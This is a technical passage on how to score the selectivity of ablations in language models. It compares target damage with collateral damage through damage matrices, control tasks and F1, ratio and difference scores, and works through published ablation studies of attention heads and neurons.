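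Setting gains to zero introduces its own bias, because it discards errors that make the mask look less harmful and keeps those that make it look more harmful. If the mask harms no control and the standard error is again 0.05, the average harm after this step is about 0.02 instead of zero. It therefore helps to publish the ordinary mean as well, and to apply the same rule to any random masks used for comparison.

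### Rows and columns of the damage matrix

All these rules summarise one row of the damage matrix. A column instead shows whether a task's own mask harms it more than the other masks do. In the invented matrix below, each mask contains the same number of components, chosen for the task the mask is named after.

| Mask chosen for | Damage to arithmetic | Damage to translation | Damage to reading |
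|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Translation | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reading | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The arithmetic mask harms arithmetic less than either of the other two masks does, even though its damage share along its own row, 0.60 / 0.65 = 0.92, makes it look highly selective. Arithmetic is fragile in this model, and the search for its components did no better than the searches for other tasks' components.

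Translation has the opposite pattern. The translation mask damages translation three times as much as any other mask does, so the search found components that translation needs in particular. But the same mask damages arithmetic even more than it damages translation, and its damage share is only 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. This result could satisfy a researcher who wants to know which components translation depends on, but not one who wants to remove translation and leave the rest of the model intact.

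To allow for both fragile tasks and strong masks, one can predict each cell as its row average plus its column average minus the average of the whole matrix. For arithmetic under its own mask, the prediction is 0.23 + 0.65 − 0.32 = 0.56, and the observed damage of 0.60 exceeds it by only 0.04. The excess is 0.11 for translation and 0.14 for reading. This method assumes that the effects of masks and tasks are additive, an assumption that fails when many cells are close to 0 or 1.

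In real matrices, too, a task's own mask is not always the one that harms it most. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* assigned 27 neurons to Chinese alone, and altering them raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by 0.009 nats per token. Altering the 232 neurons it assigned jointly to Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24. The second mask is more than eight times larger, which probably explains part of the gap, so it is better to compare masks of equal size. But the method also classed 93% of the neurons it associated with Chinese as shared with at least one other language, so the mask for Chinese alone left most of them unaltered.

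A column comparison such as Li and Subramani's can show that a task's own circuit matters no more to that task than other circuits do, but not how much removing a circuit would reduce the model's performance on other tasks.

### Near and far controls

A far control task has little in common with the target beyond needing a working model. If performance on it holds up, the ablation has not caused a general breakdown. A near control task shares most of the target's demands but lacks the one under study, so it tests whether the damage is specific to that demand. For the claim that certain heads carry out addition, writing poetry is a far control and subtraction is a near one.

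Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E3 — Selectivity*, part of an online set of criteria for interpretability claims, recommends a control task that is related to the target but has a different computational structure, such as comparing numbers when the target is subject–verb agreement. It also recommends similar baseline performance on both tasks, a condition that Huang's addition control failed because it was at its floor before the ablation. Mechanistic Validity proposes that the effect on the target should be at least twice the effect on the control, equivalent to a damage share of 0.67. That threshold is hard to interpret without knowing how closely related the control is to the target, since a ratio of 2 could be impressive if the control is subtraction but poor if it is poetry.

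Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) show the role of near controls most clearly in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They looked for attention heads that find information in a long text when the model cannot copy the answer from a matching phrase. For instance, the text might say that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris. Their method, LOCOS, measures how much each head raises the logit of the right answer by reading the relevant passage, then subtracts the head's average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text.

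To test the heads, they masked each one by replacing its query vector, which determines where the head attends, with that vector's average. The heads' attention could then no longer adapt to the content. Masking the 50 highest-ranked heads of Qwen3-8B had the following effects.

| Task | What it requires | Unmasked score | Masked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa (target) | Finding a fact by its meaning in a long text | 0.401 | 0.000 |
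| MuSiQue | Combining facts from several paragraphs | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| BABILong | Tracking an object through a long story | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Arithmetic | Adding or subtracting two numbers | – | Near baseline |
| PopQA and city–country pairs | Recalling facts learned in training | – | Near baseline |

Gema and colleagues treat the last two rows as controls. They average arithmetic, PopQA and the city–country questions into one accuracy, and subtract the relative drop in that accuracy from the relative drop on NoLiMa. They count the results on MuSiQue and BABILong as evidence that the effect carries over to other long-text tasks, not as side effects.

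The result depends largely on how the tasks are classified. As a fraction of the unmasked score, the damage is 1.00 on NoLiMa, 0.85 on MuSiQue and 0.68 on BABILong. The table below treats the damage to the three far controls as zero.

| Tasks counted as controls | Collateral damage (C) | Retention | Damage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three far controls | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three far controls, MuSiQue and BABILong | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
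| MuSiQue and BABILong | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

The loss on MuSiQue can reasonably be regarded as damage to the same ability, because the model must find facts in several paragraphs before it can combine them, and finding them is what the heads are supposed to do. Earlier work supports this view. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) reports that masking heads with high retrieval scores hurt MuSiQue more than masking the same number of random heads. In the study by Gema and colleagues, masking random heads changed the score by no more than 0.05 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and long-text task, so the loss is not simply the effect of masking 50 heads.

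However, MuSiQue requires the model to both find and combine facts, and the fall from 0.55 to 0.08 does not show which step failed. Giving the model only the necessary facts, directly before the question, would help separate the two. If the masked model could still answer, the problem would be mainly in finding the facts. If it could not, the heads would probably be doing more than retrieval.

The study's closest control task is literal retrieval, where the model can copy the answer from the text. Masking the LOCOS heads also reduced performance on this task in five of the six models, though less steeply than on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues accept that the heads are not strictly specific to non-literal retrieval. This result weakens the claim of specificity much more than intact arithmetic supports it. There is good evidence that the heads serve retrieval from the input text, but weaker evidence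 that they serve only one kind of retrieval.

The far controls are short questions, such as the sum of 47 and 23, whereas the NoLiMa texts run from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. If the mask damaged the model's handling of long inputs in general, these controls would not detect it. A better control would put the same arithmetic question after several thousand tokens of irrelevant text, so that the prompt is long but answering requires no retrieval from that text.

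Assigning each task a role before running the ablation (target, expected to fall with the target, or control) makes it harder to call a damaged task "related" after seeing the results. Tasks expected to fall with the target should be left out of C, and damage to them should not count as independent evidence of selectivity, because a mask that broke the whole model would damage them too.

### A matrix of 46 tasks

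Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, made this kind of decision for whole groups of tasks. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning, 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning.

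Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "the keys are" and "the key is". Han and colleagues made a quick estimate of each MLP neuron's causal effect by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two versions by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of the neurons that supported the right answer, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. Then they ran the model on each of the other tasks and replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on the alternative version of the problem.

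With 46 masks and 46 tasks, the matrix has 2,116 cells. Han and colleagues left out the 46 on the diagonal, where each mask is tested on the task it was chosen for, because a mask would trivially harm that task. The other 2,070 cells show whether a mask harms other tasks in the same domain more than tasks in other domains. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% within the domain and by 2.5% outside it.

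| Domain | Its masks, other tasks in the domain | Its masks, tasks in other domains | Other domains' masks, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | 0.46% | 0.38% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.01% | 1.91% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.14% | 4.22% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 1.99% | 3.72% |

The result is clearest for language. Language masks remove 20.4% of the accuracy on other language tasks but less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains, a ratio of about 44. If the language tasks are the target and the rest are controls, retention is above 0.99 and the damage share is 0.98.

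Without the diagonal, however, the target is the rest of the domain rather than the task used to choose the neurons. A mask for subject–verb agreement counts as selective here if it also damages the agreement between words like "this" and "boy", but that damage would be collateral for a claim about subject–verb agreement alone. The study therefore supports a claim about domains and provides little evidence about whether individual tasks have their own components.

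Leaving out the diagonal also leaves near-duplicate tasks in the averages. Three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a determiner and a noun, with regular nouns, with irregular nouns, or with an adjective between the two words. Several arithmetic tasks appear once in symbols and once in words. Damage from one such task to another is almost as trivial as damage on the diagonal, so it probably raises the averages within domains. Averaging within families of similar tasks first would reduce this effect. It would also stop formal reasoning, which accounts for 20 of the 38 non-language tasks, from dominating the average collateral damage of the language masks.

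Social reasoning shows the difference between rows and columns. Along the row, social masks did 4.0 times as much damage to other social tasks as to tasks in other domains. Down the column, social tasks lost only 2.1 times as much under social masks as under masks from other domains, because masks from other domains hurt social tasks almost twice as much as social masks hurt tasks in those domains. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.074 for the row and p = 0.146 for the column), so the evidence for a separate set of social neurons is weaker than for the other three domains.

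The size of the effects also depends on the intervention. Han and colleagues' main method uses activity from the alternative problem, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer rather than only removing information. When they instead set the language neurons of Qwen2.5-32B to zero, other language tasks lost 8.5% and non-language tasks lost 0.7%, compared with 19.6% and 0.4% under the main method. Language tasks still lost more, but the ratio between the two losses fell from 49 to 12.

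They also varied the size of the masks in this model, this time across all four domains.

| Neurons masked | Damage within the domain | Damage outside it | Retention | Damage share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 15.0% | 1.16% | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Top 0.1% | 18.3% | 2.04% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 29.0% | 6.20% | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Top 5% | 43.0% | 16.64% | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Larger masks reduce target performance more, but they score lower on both retention and damage share. The smallest mask scores best on both, although it removes only about a third as much target performance as the largest.

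## Combining target and collateral damage in one number

Ranking masks by target damage (T) favours destructive masks, while ranking them by retention or damage share favours small ones. Choosing between masks therefore requires a trade-off between target and collateral damage, and each formula that combines them weights the two differently.

When one mask does more target damage and less collateral damage (C) than another, any sensible formula ranks it as more selective. For example, Bair and colleagues found five heads in Qwen2.5-7B whose removal lowered performance by 60.5 points on GSM8K and 1.0 point on the general benchmarks. Removing the universal head in the same model lowered performance by 40.5 points on mathematics and 5.1 on the general benchmarks, so the five heads rank first. The formulas can disagree only when one mask does more of both kinds of damage.

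### The formulas

- Difference: T − C
- Ratio: T / C
- Retention F1, the harmonic mean of T and retention: 2T(1 − C) / (T + 1 − C)
- Damage-share F1, the harmonic mean of T and damage share: 2T / (1 + T + C)
- Damage-share Fβ, a weighted version: (1 + β²)T / (β² + T + C)

The fourth formula is F1 with damage share as precision and T as recall, simplified by multiplying top and bottom by (T + C) / T. The fifth gives more weight to damage share when β is below 1 and to T when β is above 1.

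The difference is the most common of these measures in ablation work. Huang uses it to measure specificity. Gema and colleagues call it the Dissociation Score and treat the number of masked heads that maximises it as the most specific depth of ablation. Mechanistic Validity's threshold of 2 applies to the ratio. The retention F1 resembles the harmonic mean that Canby and colleagues use for interventions on a model's internal representations.

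The damage-share F1 treats T as a mask's recall and damage share as its precision, by analogy. No published paper seems to use the terms this way. The closest use is in *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models close brackets in code. In that study, a component has high recall if it promotes the right token whenever that token is the answer, and high precision if it promotes the token only then. Most attention heads and neurons scored low on both, a few had high recall, and none had high precision. These scores describe what a component adds to the output of the intact model, which may differ from what the model loses when the component is removed.

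### Four test masks

Four invented masks show how the formulas behave. One has no effect, one destroys every ability, one halves every ability, and one removes half of the target ability and leaves the controls intact.

| Mask | T | C | Difference | Ratio | Retention F1 | Damage-share F1 | Damage-share F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total destruction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
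| Uniform half damage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clean half removal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | Infinite | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

(The damage share of a mask with no effect is undefined, but the simplified formula for its F1 gives 0, which is a reasonable convention.)

The damage-share F1 gives 0.67 both to a mask that destroys the whole model and to one that removes half of the target task and harms nothing else. The first mask has T = 1 and a damage share of 0.5, while the second has T = 0.5 and a damage share of 1. Because the two values are swapped, any formula that treats them alike gives both masks the same score. The ordinary average is 0.75, the geometric mean is 0.71, and the minimum is 0.5. Christen, Ziyad and Nanayakkara, in *Consistently evaluating data linkage classification results*, warn that the same problem arises when evaluating classifiers, since different outcomes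 can produce the same value of a measure and a researcher may then choose the worse method.

A transformation that Hand and colleagues propose for classifiers makes the cause easier to see. They replace F1 with F* = F1 / (2 − F1), which changes the values but never the ranking. For the damage-share F1, the result is

F* = T / (1 + C)

F* is the overlap between the intended and actual damage, as a share of all damage that was either intended or done. The intended damage is the whole target ability, or 1, and the actual damage is T + C. They overlap by T and together cover 1 + C. Collateral damage can at most halve the score when C is a mean or a worst case, because C is then at most 1. A mask that destroys the target along with everything else therefore still scores 0.5.

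The retention F1 correctly gives total destruction a score of 0, because retention is 0, but it can misrank masks that do partial damage. If a mask does the same damage d to every task, the denominator is d + 1 − d = 1 and the score is 2d(1 − d). This is 0.18 when d is 0.1, 0.50 when d is 0.5, and 0.18 again when d is 0.9. An unselective mask can therefore score 0.50, while a mask that removes 30% of the target and harms nothing else scores 0.46. The damage-share F1 also ranks these two masks in the wrong order.

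The difference T − C is 0 whenever the mask harms the target and the controls equally, however large the harm. Similarly, Youden's J, a statistic for classifiers that equals recall plus specificity minus 1, has an expected value of 0 for a classifier that guesses, however often it guesses "yes". If T replaces recall and retention (1 − C) replaces specificity, J becomes T + (1 − C) − 1, which is T − C. The difference can also be negative, down to −1, if the mask harms the controls more than the target, and setting negative values to zero would hide this.

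The ratio T/C is 1 for uniform damage, so its neutral point is equally clear. However, it is unstable when C is small, as it is for the most selective masks. With T = 0.5, the ratio is 25 if C is 0.02, 50 if C is 0.01 and 500 if C is 0.001. Few benchmarks have enough questions to tell these values of C apart. The damage share contains the same information, since it equals the ratio divided by one plus the ratio, but it changes only from 0.96 to 0.98 to 0.998. As long as C is positive, the two rank masks identically, so there is little reason to prefer the ratio. If C is negative, the ratio is negative too, and a mask that slightly improves the controls appears worse than one that does uniform damage.

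### Why a harmonic mean punishes imbalance

The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of the values' reciprocals. Small values have large reciprocals, so they affect the result most. For 0.9 and 0.1, the reciprocals are 1.11 and 10, their average is 5.56, and the harmonic mean is 0.18. The table compares the harmonic mean with other ways of combining two numbers that add up to 1.

| Values | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
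|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The geometric mean (the square root of the product) is more lenient than the harmonic mean, and the minimum is stricter than both. The minimum ignores the larger value, so it can fail to separate two masks that even the retention F1 separates. For example, the minimum of T and retention is 0.5 for both uniform half damage and clean half removal, because T is 0.5 in both cases and retention is at least 0.5.

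*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses F1 to match learned features to properties of the input, and gives a lower bound on the components of F1. If F1 is α, neither component can be below α / (2 − α), so a retention F1 of 0.8 implies that T is at least 0.67 and C is at most 0.33. The paper also describes F1 as very conservative. A feature with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.02 has an F1 of about 0.04, even though it carries some information about the property.

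Mild imbalance lowers the harmonic mean very little, however. *An Accuracy-Aware Extension to LRP-Based Pruning for CNNs* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2025) uses the harmonic mean of an image network's accuracies on different classes to control how many filters are removed at a time. If the mean has fallen after a round of removal, the method removes fewer filters at a time. Two classes at 90% give a mean of 0.90, while one at 100% and the other at 80% give 0.89. The mean falls to zero only if accuracy on one class falls to zero.

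The harmonic mean penalizes imbalance between T and retention, which is different from penalizing side effects. Clean half removal has no side effects but is unbalanced, because its retention is 1 and its T is only 0.5. The harmonic mean therefore gives a large reward for raising T, even if doing so harms the controls. The table below shows how much additional collateral damage would cancel out a gain of 0.01 in T under each formula, starting from two different masks.

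| Score | Starting from T = 0.5, C = 0.1 | Starting from T = 0.9, C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Ratio | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Retention F1 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| Damage-share F1 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Damage-share F0.5 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

A score's exchange rate is the increase in collateral damage that offsets a small gain in target damage, divided by that gain. Under the retention F1, this rate depends heavily on the starting point. It is more than 3 for a weak, clean mask and less than a third for a strong, dirty one. The damage-share F1 weights target damage more heavily at both points. Its rate is (1 + C) / T, which is never below 1, so it never weights collateral damage more heavily than target damage. The difference between target and collateral damage has the same rate everywhere.

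### What the difference leaves out

The difference is also flawed, because it mixes selectivity with strength. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* scores each attention head by target damage minus the largest damage to any control, measuring both as the drop in the right answer's log-probability. It then ablates the five highest-scoring heads for each type of question. The table gives four of its results for a Llama model, with the ratio added.

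| Type of question | Target damage | Largest control damage | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.166 | 0.005 | 0.161 | 33 |
| Facts | 0.271 | −0.007 | 0.278 | −39 |
| Dates | 1.206 | 0.721 | 0.485 | 1.7 |
| Digits | 0.545 | 0.014 | 0.531 | 39 |

The mask for dates has three times the difference of the mask for maths, but its worst side effect is more than half as large as its intended effect. The mask for maths has almost no side effects but also does little damage to maths. The masks for dates and digits have similar differences for opposite reasons. The paper classifies all four masks as cleanly selective, which seems generous for dates. The ratio separates dates from the others, but it gives the mask for facts a meaningless negative value because one control loss was slightly below zero.

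Neither F1 score can be calculated from these figures, because a loss in log-probability has no natural upper limit. A loss of 1.206 becomes a proportion only when divided by a reference, such as the loss from guessing. The difference and the ratio require only that both losses be in the same unit. That makes them convenient, but it also lets researchers skip the question of whether a unit of loss means the same thing on both tasks.

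*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) gives an example where this matters a great deal. Sheng and Fu trained small transformers to predict the next step of short formal proofs. "Atomic" tasks require one rule of logic, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, while "compositional" tasks combine several. For each compositional task, they identified the components in its circuit that were not in the circuits of its atomic parts. They called these components bridge nodes and tested whether the model needs them specifically for combining rules.

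They define task selectivity as a difference, with the average of two atomic tasks as the control:

S = (drop on the compositional task) − (average drop on its two atomic tasks)

Because any large ablation might produce some difference, they also ablated equally large sets of bridge and non-bridge nodes, matched by type and layer. Relative selectivity is then a difference between two differences:

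R = S for the bridge nodes − S for the non-bridge nodes

A positive R is supposed to show that the bridge nodes are the more selective set. In one model, though, R reached +70 percentage points on a compositional task called nested OR, even though ablating all 54,391 bridge nodes had no measurable effect. Accuracy on nested OR stayed at exactly 30.0%, and accuracy on the atomic tasks stayed at 97.5% or above.

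The second term probably explains this. Sheng and Fu give the separate accuracies for another model, where ablating the matched non-bridge nodes eliminated nearly all accuracy on both the compositional and atomic tasks. If the same happened here, the compositional task lost all of its 30 points and the atomic tasks lost about 100, so S for the non-bridge nodes was 30 − 100 = −70. Subtracting −70 from 0 gives +70. A different task in this model fits the explanation. Its baseline was 53.5%, removing its bridge nodes did not change that, and R was +46.5, which is 100 − 53.5.

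In such cases R measures how badly the model did the compositional task before the ablation. Dividing each drop by its own baseline would fix this. Ablating the non-bridge nodes would then count as a 100% drop on every task, S would be 0 for both sets, and R would also be 0.

A mask with a real selective effect received a much lower R. In a model trained with 75% of its weights held at zero, ablating all the bridge nodes for nested OR reduced accuracy on that task from 97.5% to 29.5% and left both atomic tasks at 100%, so S was 68 points. R was only about +12, partly because the matched comparison could include just 5,010 of the 20,509 bridge nodes. A reader who saw only R would rank the two results in the wrong order. Sheng and Fu caution that R can be positive when the bridge nodes have little effect, and they publish the raw accuracies with it.

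### Five specific heads against one universal head

The experiment by Bair and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B is a good test of the formulas because there is a trade-off between its two main masks. Ablating the five mathematics heads does less target damage than ablating the universal head, but also far less collateral damage.

Bair and colleagues found the five heads without testing each one separately. They ran the model on 100 GSM8K problems under 100 different masks, each zeroing about 2% of the heads, so they masked each head about twice. They then used a regression that assumes most heads have no effect to estimate how much each head contributed to the drops in accuracy. They zeroed the five heads with the largest estimated contributions and measured the effect on the full benchmarks.

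The search measured only target damage and sometimes returned universal heads, which Bair and colleagues removed from the lists and studied separately. A combined score might separate these heads automatically.

Masking the five heads lowers scores by 50.4 points on mathematics (the average of a 40.6-point drop on GSM8K and a 60.2-point drop on arithmetic) and by 1.0 point on the general benchmarks. Masking the universal head (L1H29 in the paper) lowers them by 81.3 and 37.9 points, respectively. The paper also gives the unmasked scores, so the two ablations can be compared using three denominators. Each cell below lists the value for the five heads first.

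| Measure | Points / 100 | Share of baseline | Share of above-chance performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.504 vs 0.813 | 0.612 vs 0.992 | 0.612 vs 0.992 |
| C | 0.010 vs 0.379 | 0.014 vs 0.542 | 0.025 vs 0.912 |
| Difference | 0.49 vs 0.43 | 0.60 vs 0.45 | 0.59 vs 0.08 |
| Ratio | 50 vs 2.1 | 45 vs 1.8 | 25 vs 1.1 |
| Retention F1 | 0.67 vs 0.70 | 0.76 vs 0.63 | 0.75 vs 0.16 |
| Damage-share F1 | 0.67 vs 0.74 | 0.75 vs 0.78 | 0.75 vs 0.68 |
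| Damage-share F0.5 | 0.82 vs 0.70 | 0.87 vs 0.70 | 0.86 vs 0.58 |

With raw points, both F1 scores rank the head that breaks the whole model above the mathematics heads. The other three scores rank the mathematics heads higher, though the difference score does so only narrowly. Dividing by the baseline reverses the ranking for the retention F1 but not for the damage-share F1. All five scores agree only with above-chance denominators.

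The general benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag, ARC Challenge and MMLU have four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%, and BoolQ has yes/no questions, so guessing earns about 50%. With the universal head removed, the model scored 30.0% on HellaSwag, 22.8% on ARC Challenge, 23.2% on MMLU and 58.9% on BoolQ. It had lost nearly all of its above-chance accuracy, but the average loss was only 37.9 points. (The above-chance column caps the damage on ARC Challenge and MMLU at 1, since both scores fell below 25%.) Here the choice of denominator matters at least as much as the choice of formula, and the above-chance version is by far the most accurate description of a model whose output has broken down.

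Stricter means would not have helped with the raw points. The geometric mean of T and retention is 0.71 for both masks. The minimum is 0.50 for the five heads and 0.62 for the universal head. These formulas all reward balance, and the five heads are the less balanced mask.

The general benchmarks also leave out the worst of the damage. Ablating the universal head lowered code-generation accuracy by 63.4 points, to zero on both programming benchmarks. If C is the larger of the general and code losses, measured in points, it rises from 0.379 to 0.634, the difference falls from 0.43 to 0.18, and the retention F1 falls from 0.70 to 0.50. If losses are measured as shares of the baseline instead, C is 1, the difference is −0.01, and the retention F1 is 0, but the damage-share F1 is still 0.66.

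Bair and colleagues do not report how ablating the five mathematics heads affects code, so the comparison under this rule is incomplete. The missing result is unlikely to change the ranking by retention F1 in points, because ablating the five heads would have to lower the code score by about 49 points for them to score as low as the universal head. But under the damage-share F1, a loss of 1.3 points on code would be enough for the universal head to rank higher again, and ablating five randomly chosen heads lowers the code score by an average of 1.9 points.

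The ratio's weakness becomes clear when the number of masked heads varies. For one run of the search, Bair and colleagues report results for masking the top head alone, the top two, and so on.

| Heads masked | Loss on GSM8K (points) | Loss on general benchmarks (points) | Ratio | Difference | Retention F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1 | 0.0 | Infinite | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 30.7 | 0.1 | 307 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
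| 3 | 33.8 | 0.4 | 85 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 39.6 | 0.5 | 79 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 48.4 | 1.1 | 44 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The ratio is best with one head, while every other score in the table is best with all five. The ratio's fall from 307 to 85 comes almost entirely from a 0.3-point change in general accuracy, which is smaller than the variation between runs of the search.

The difference does not always favour the specific mask. Bair and colleagues also searched for heads that code generation depends on. Ablating their five code heads lowered scores by an average of 13.8 points on the two programming benchmarks and 0.7 on the general ones. Ablating a different universal head, in the model's first layer, lowered them by 47.0 and 13.2 points. The difference is 0.13 for the code heads and 0.34 for the universal head. Both F1 scores and the F0.5 also favour the universal head by wide margins, and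 only the ratio favours the code heads (20 to 3.6).

The gap narrows when the control is the task with the largest loss. Ablating the universal head lowered HellaSwag by 32.4 points, which reduces its difference to 0.15. Ablating the code heads lowered their worst control by 1.1 points, which gives a difference of 0.13. Ablating the code heads is more selective, but it removes so little of the ability that a score that also rewards thoroughness tends to rank it lower. Whether that ranking is a mistake depends on what the researcher wants the mask for.

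### Criticisms of the F-measure

F1 belongs to a family of scores called the F-measure, which comes from research on search engines. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces the measure to a 1979 textbook by C. J. van Rijsbergen. His weight β is how many times more important recall is to the user than precision. He justified the harmonic mean by arguing that at some point a user will refuse to give up any more precision for another unit of recall. Christen and colleagues find little theoretical justification for using this mean to judge classifiers in general, and note that many papers adopt F1 only because others in the field do.

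Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, makes a stronger case against F1. His main example is software that labels words as nouns or verbs. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a program that always answers "noun" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90%. Its F1 is 0.95, although it can't tell the two uses apart. Powers points out that the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means and the minimum all belong to one family, and that combining precision and recall with any member of that family, whatever the weights, gives this program a score between 0.90 and 1.00. He recommends informedness, another name for Youden's J, which is 0 for this program.

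The program that always answers "noun" corresponds to the mask that destroys every ability. That mask's damage-share Fβ is (1 + β²) / (2 + β²), which falls as β gets smaller but stays above 0.5 for every positive β.

Powers also objects, as he had in *Evaluation*, that F1 ignores true negatives. In ablation, the control performance that survives corresponds to true negatives. The objection therefore applies to the damage-share F1, which has no term for retention, but not to the retention F1. Another advantage of the retention F1 is that it gives total destruction a score of 0.

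Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, show that F1 is also an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall, but its weights depend on the method being evaluated, so comparing two methods by F1 applies different weights to each. They argue that the weights should instead reflect the problem and the user's priorities.

When applied to ablation, the damage-share F1 gives T a weight of 1 / (1 + T + C) and damage share the remaining weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, with damage measured in points, the five mathematics heads have T = 0.504 and a damage share of 0.98. The universal head has T = 0.813 and a damage share of 0.68. The weights and results are as follows.

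| Weights taken from | Weight on T | Weight on damage share | Five mathematics heads | Universal head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics heads | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Universal head | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The published-style comparison of 0.67 with 0.74 uses the first row for the five heads and the second row for the universal head. The five heads would score higher if both masks were given the universal head's weights, while giving both the five heads' weights would widen the universal head's lead. So the F1 ranking does not reflect a fixed weighting of thoroughness and cleanness.

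Hand and Christen's remedy is to compare methods only when they flag the same number of items. Masks can likewise be compared at the same total damage, T + C. All the formulas then rank masks in the same order, because a mask with a higher T always has a lower C. Adding or removing components can bring the totals close, but if a single head does a great deal of damage, that damage can't be reduced without using finer components.

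### Choosing the weight in advance

The main reply to these criticisms is that a measure should fit its purpose. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) argues, in response to Powers, that whether to disregard negative examples, or performance at chance level, depends on one's aims. A person using a search engine does not care how many irrelevant pages stayed hidden. A researcher who wants a complete list of the components that a task uses may accept some that other tasks also use, and could reasonably choose β = 2. A researcher who claims that certain heads are specific to mathematics should care more about side effects, so β = 0.5 is a better choice because it gives damage share 80% of the weight in the harmonic mean.

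Computed from the raw points for Llama-3.1-8B, the damage-share Fβ is higher for the five mathematics heads when β is below 0.77 and higher for the universal head when β is above it. For code generation, the five code heads score higher than the universal head only when β is below 0.21. These thresholds show how strongly one must object to side effects to prefer the specific mask. Researchers should fix β before the ablation, because they could easily choose a value afterwards that gives a favoured mask the higher score.

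The reply does not fully meet Hand and Christen's objection. For any β, the weight on T in the equivalent ordinary average is β² / (β² + T + C), which still changes from mask to mask. A more transparent way to state a preference is to put a price on collateral damage:

score = T − λC

Here λ is the amount of target damage that the researcher would give up to avoid one unit of collateral damage. It is the same for every mask, just as the trade-off is constant along the straight, parallel isocost lines that Powers describes for comparing classifiers by recall and false-positive rate. When λ = 1, the score is the plain difference, and uniform damage scores 0. When λ is greater than 1, uniform damage scores below 0, which suits a claim that the damage is specific to the target.

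In raw points, the five mathematics heads score better than the universal head when λ is above 0.84, so a researcher who counts both kinds of damage equally (λ = 1) would prefer them. The code heads do so only when λ is above 2.7. With above-chance denominators, the threshold for the mathematics heads falls to 0.43, because the universal head's side effects then appear close to full size.

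## The same trade-off in probing, model editing and unlearning

Researchers in several neighbouring fields also try to change one thing inside a model and leave the rest alone. In causal probing, they alter how a model represents a property of its input. In model editing, they insert a new fact, and in unlearning, they remove something the model learned in training. Each field has its own formulas for combining the intended effect with the side effects, and most have a close counterpart in ablation.

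### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues study interventions on the vector that a model computes at one layer. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the subject is singular, so the missing verb should be too. A counterfactual intervention replaces one value of a property with another. Here, it might try to make the vector represent a plural subject without changing how it represents "keys". Concept removal tries to erase the property so that the vector favours neither value.

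To check the result, they use validation probes, which are classifiers that give a probability for each value of a property. Each intervention they test uses its own classifier to determine how to move the vector, so it could change that classifier's output and little else. They therefore train the validation probes on different sentences. They also select those sentences so that the subject's number is independent of the other noun's. Otherwise, a probe for the subject's number could partly rely on "keys".

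The scores use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions:

δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Completeness measures how close the probe's output is to a goal after the intervention:

- Counterfactual: completeness = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal)
- Concept removal: completeness = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] × δ(P_after, P_goal)

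The goal is a probability of 1 for the new value in a counterfactual intervention, and equal probabilities for all k possible values in concept removal. No distribution can be further than (k − 1) / k from equal probabilities, so for removal the distance is multiplied by k / (k − 1). With two values, the maximum distance is 0.5, so without this factor an intervention that did nothing could score 0.5. If the probe still gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after an attempted removal, the distance is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

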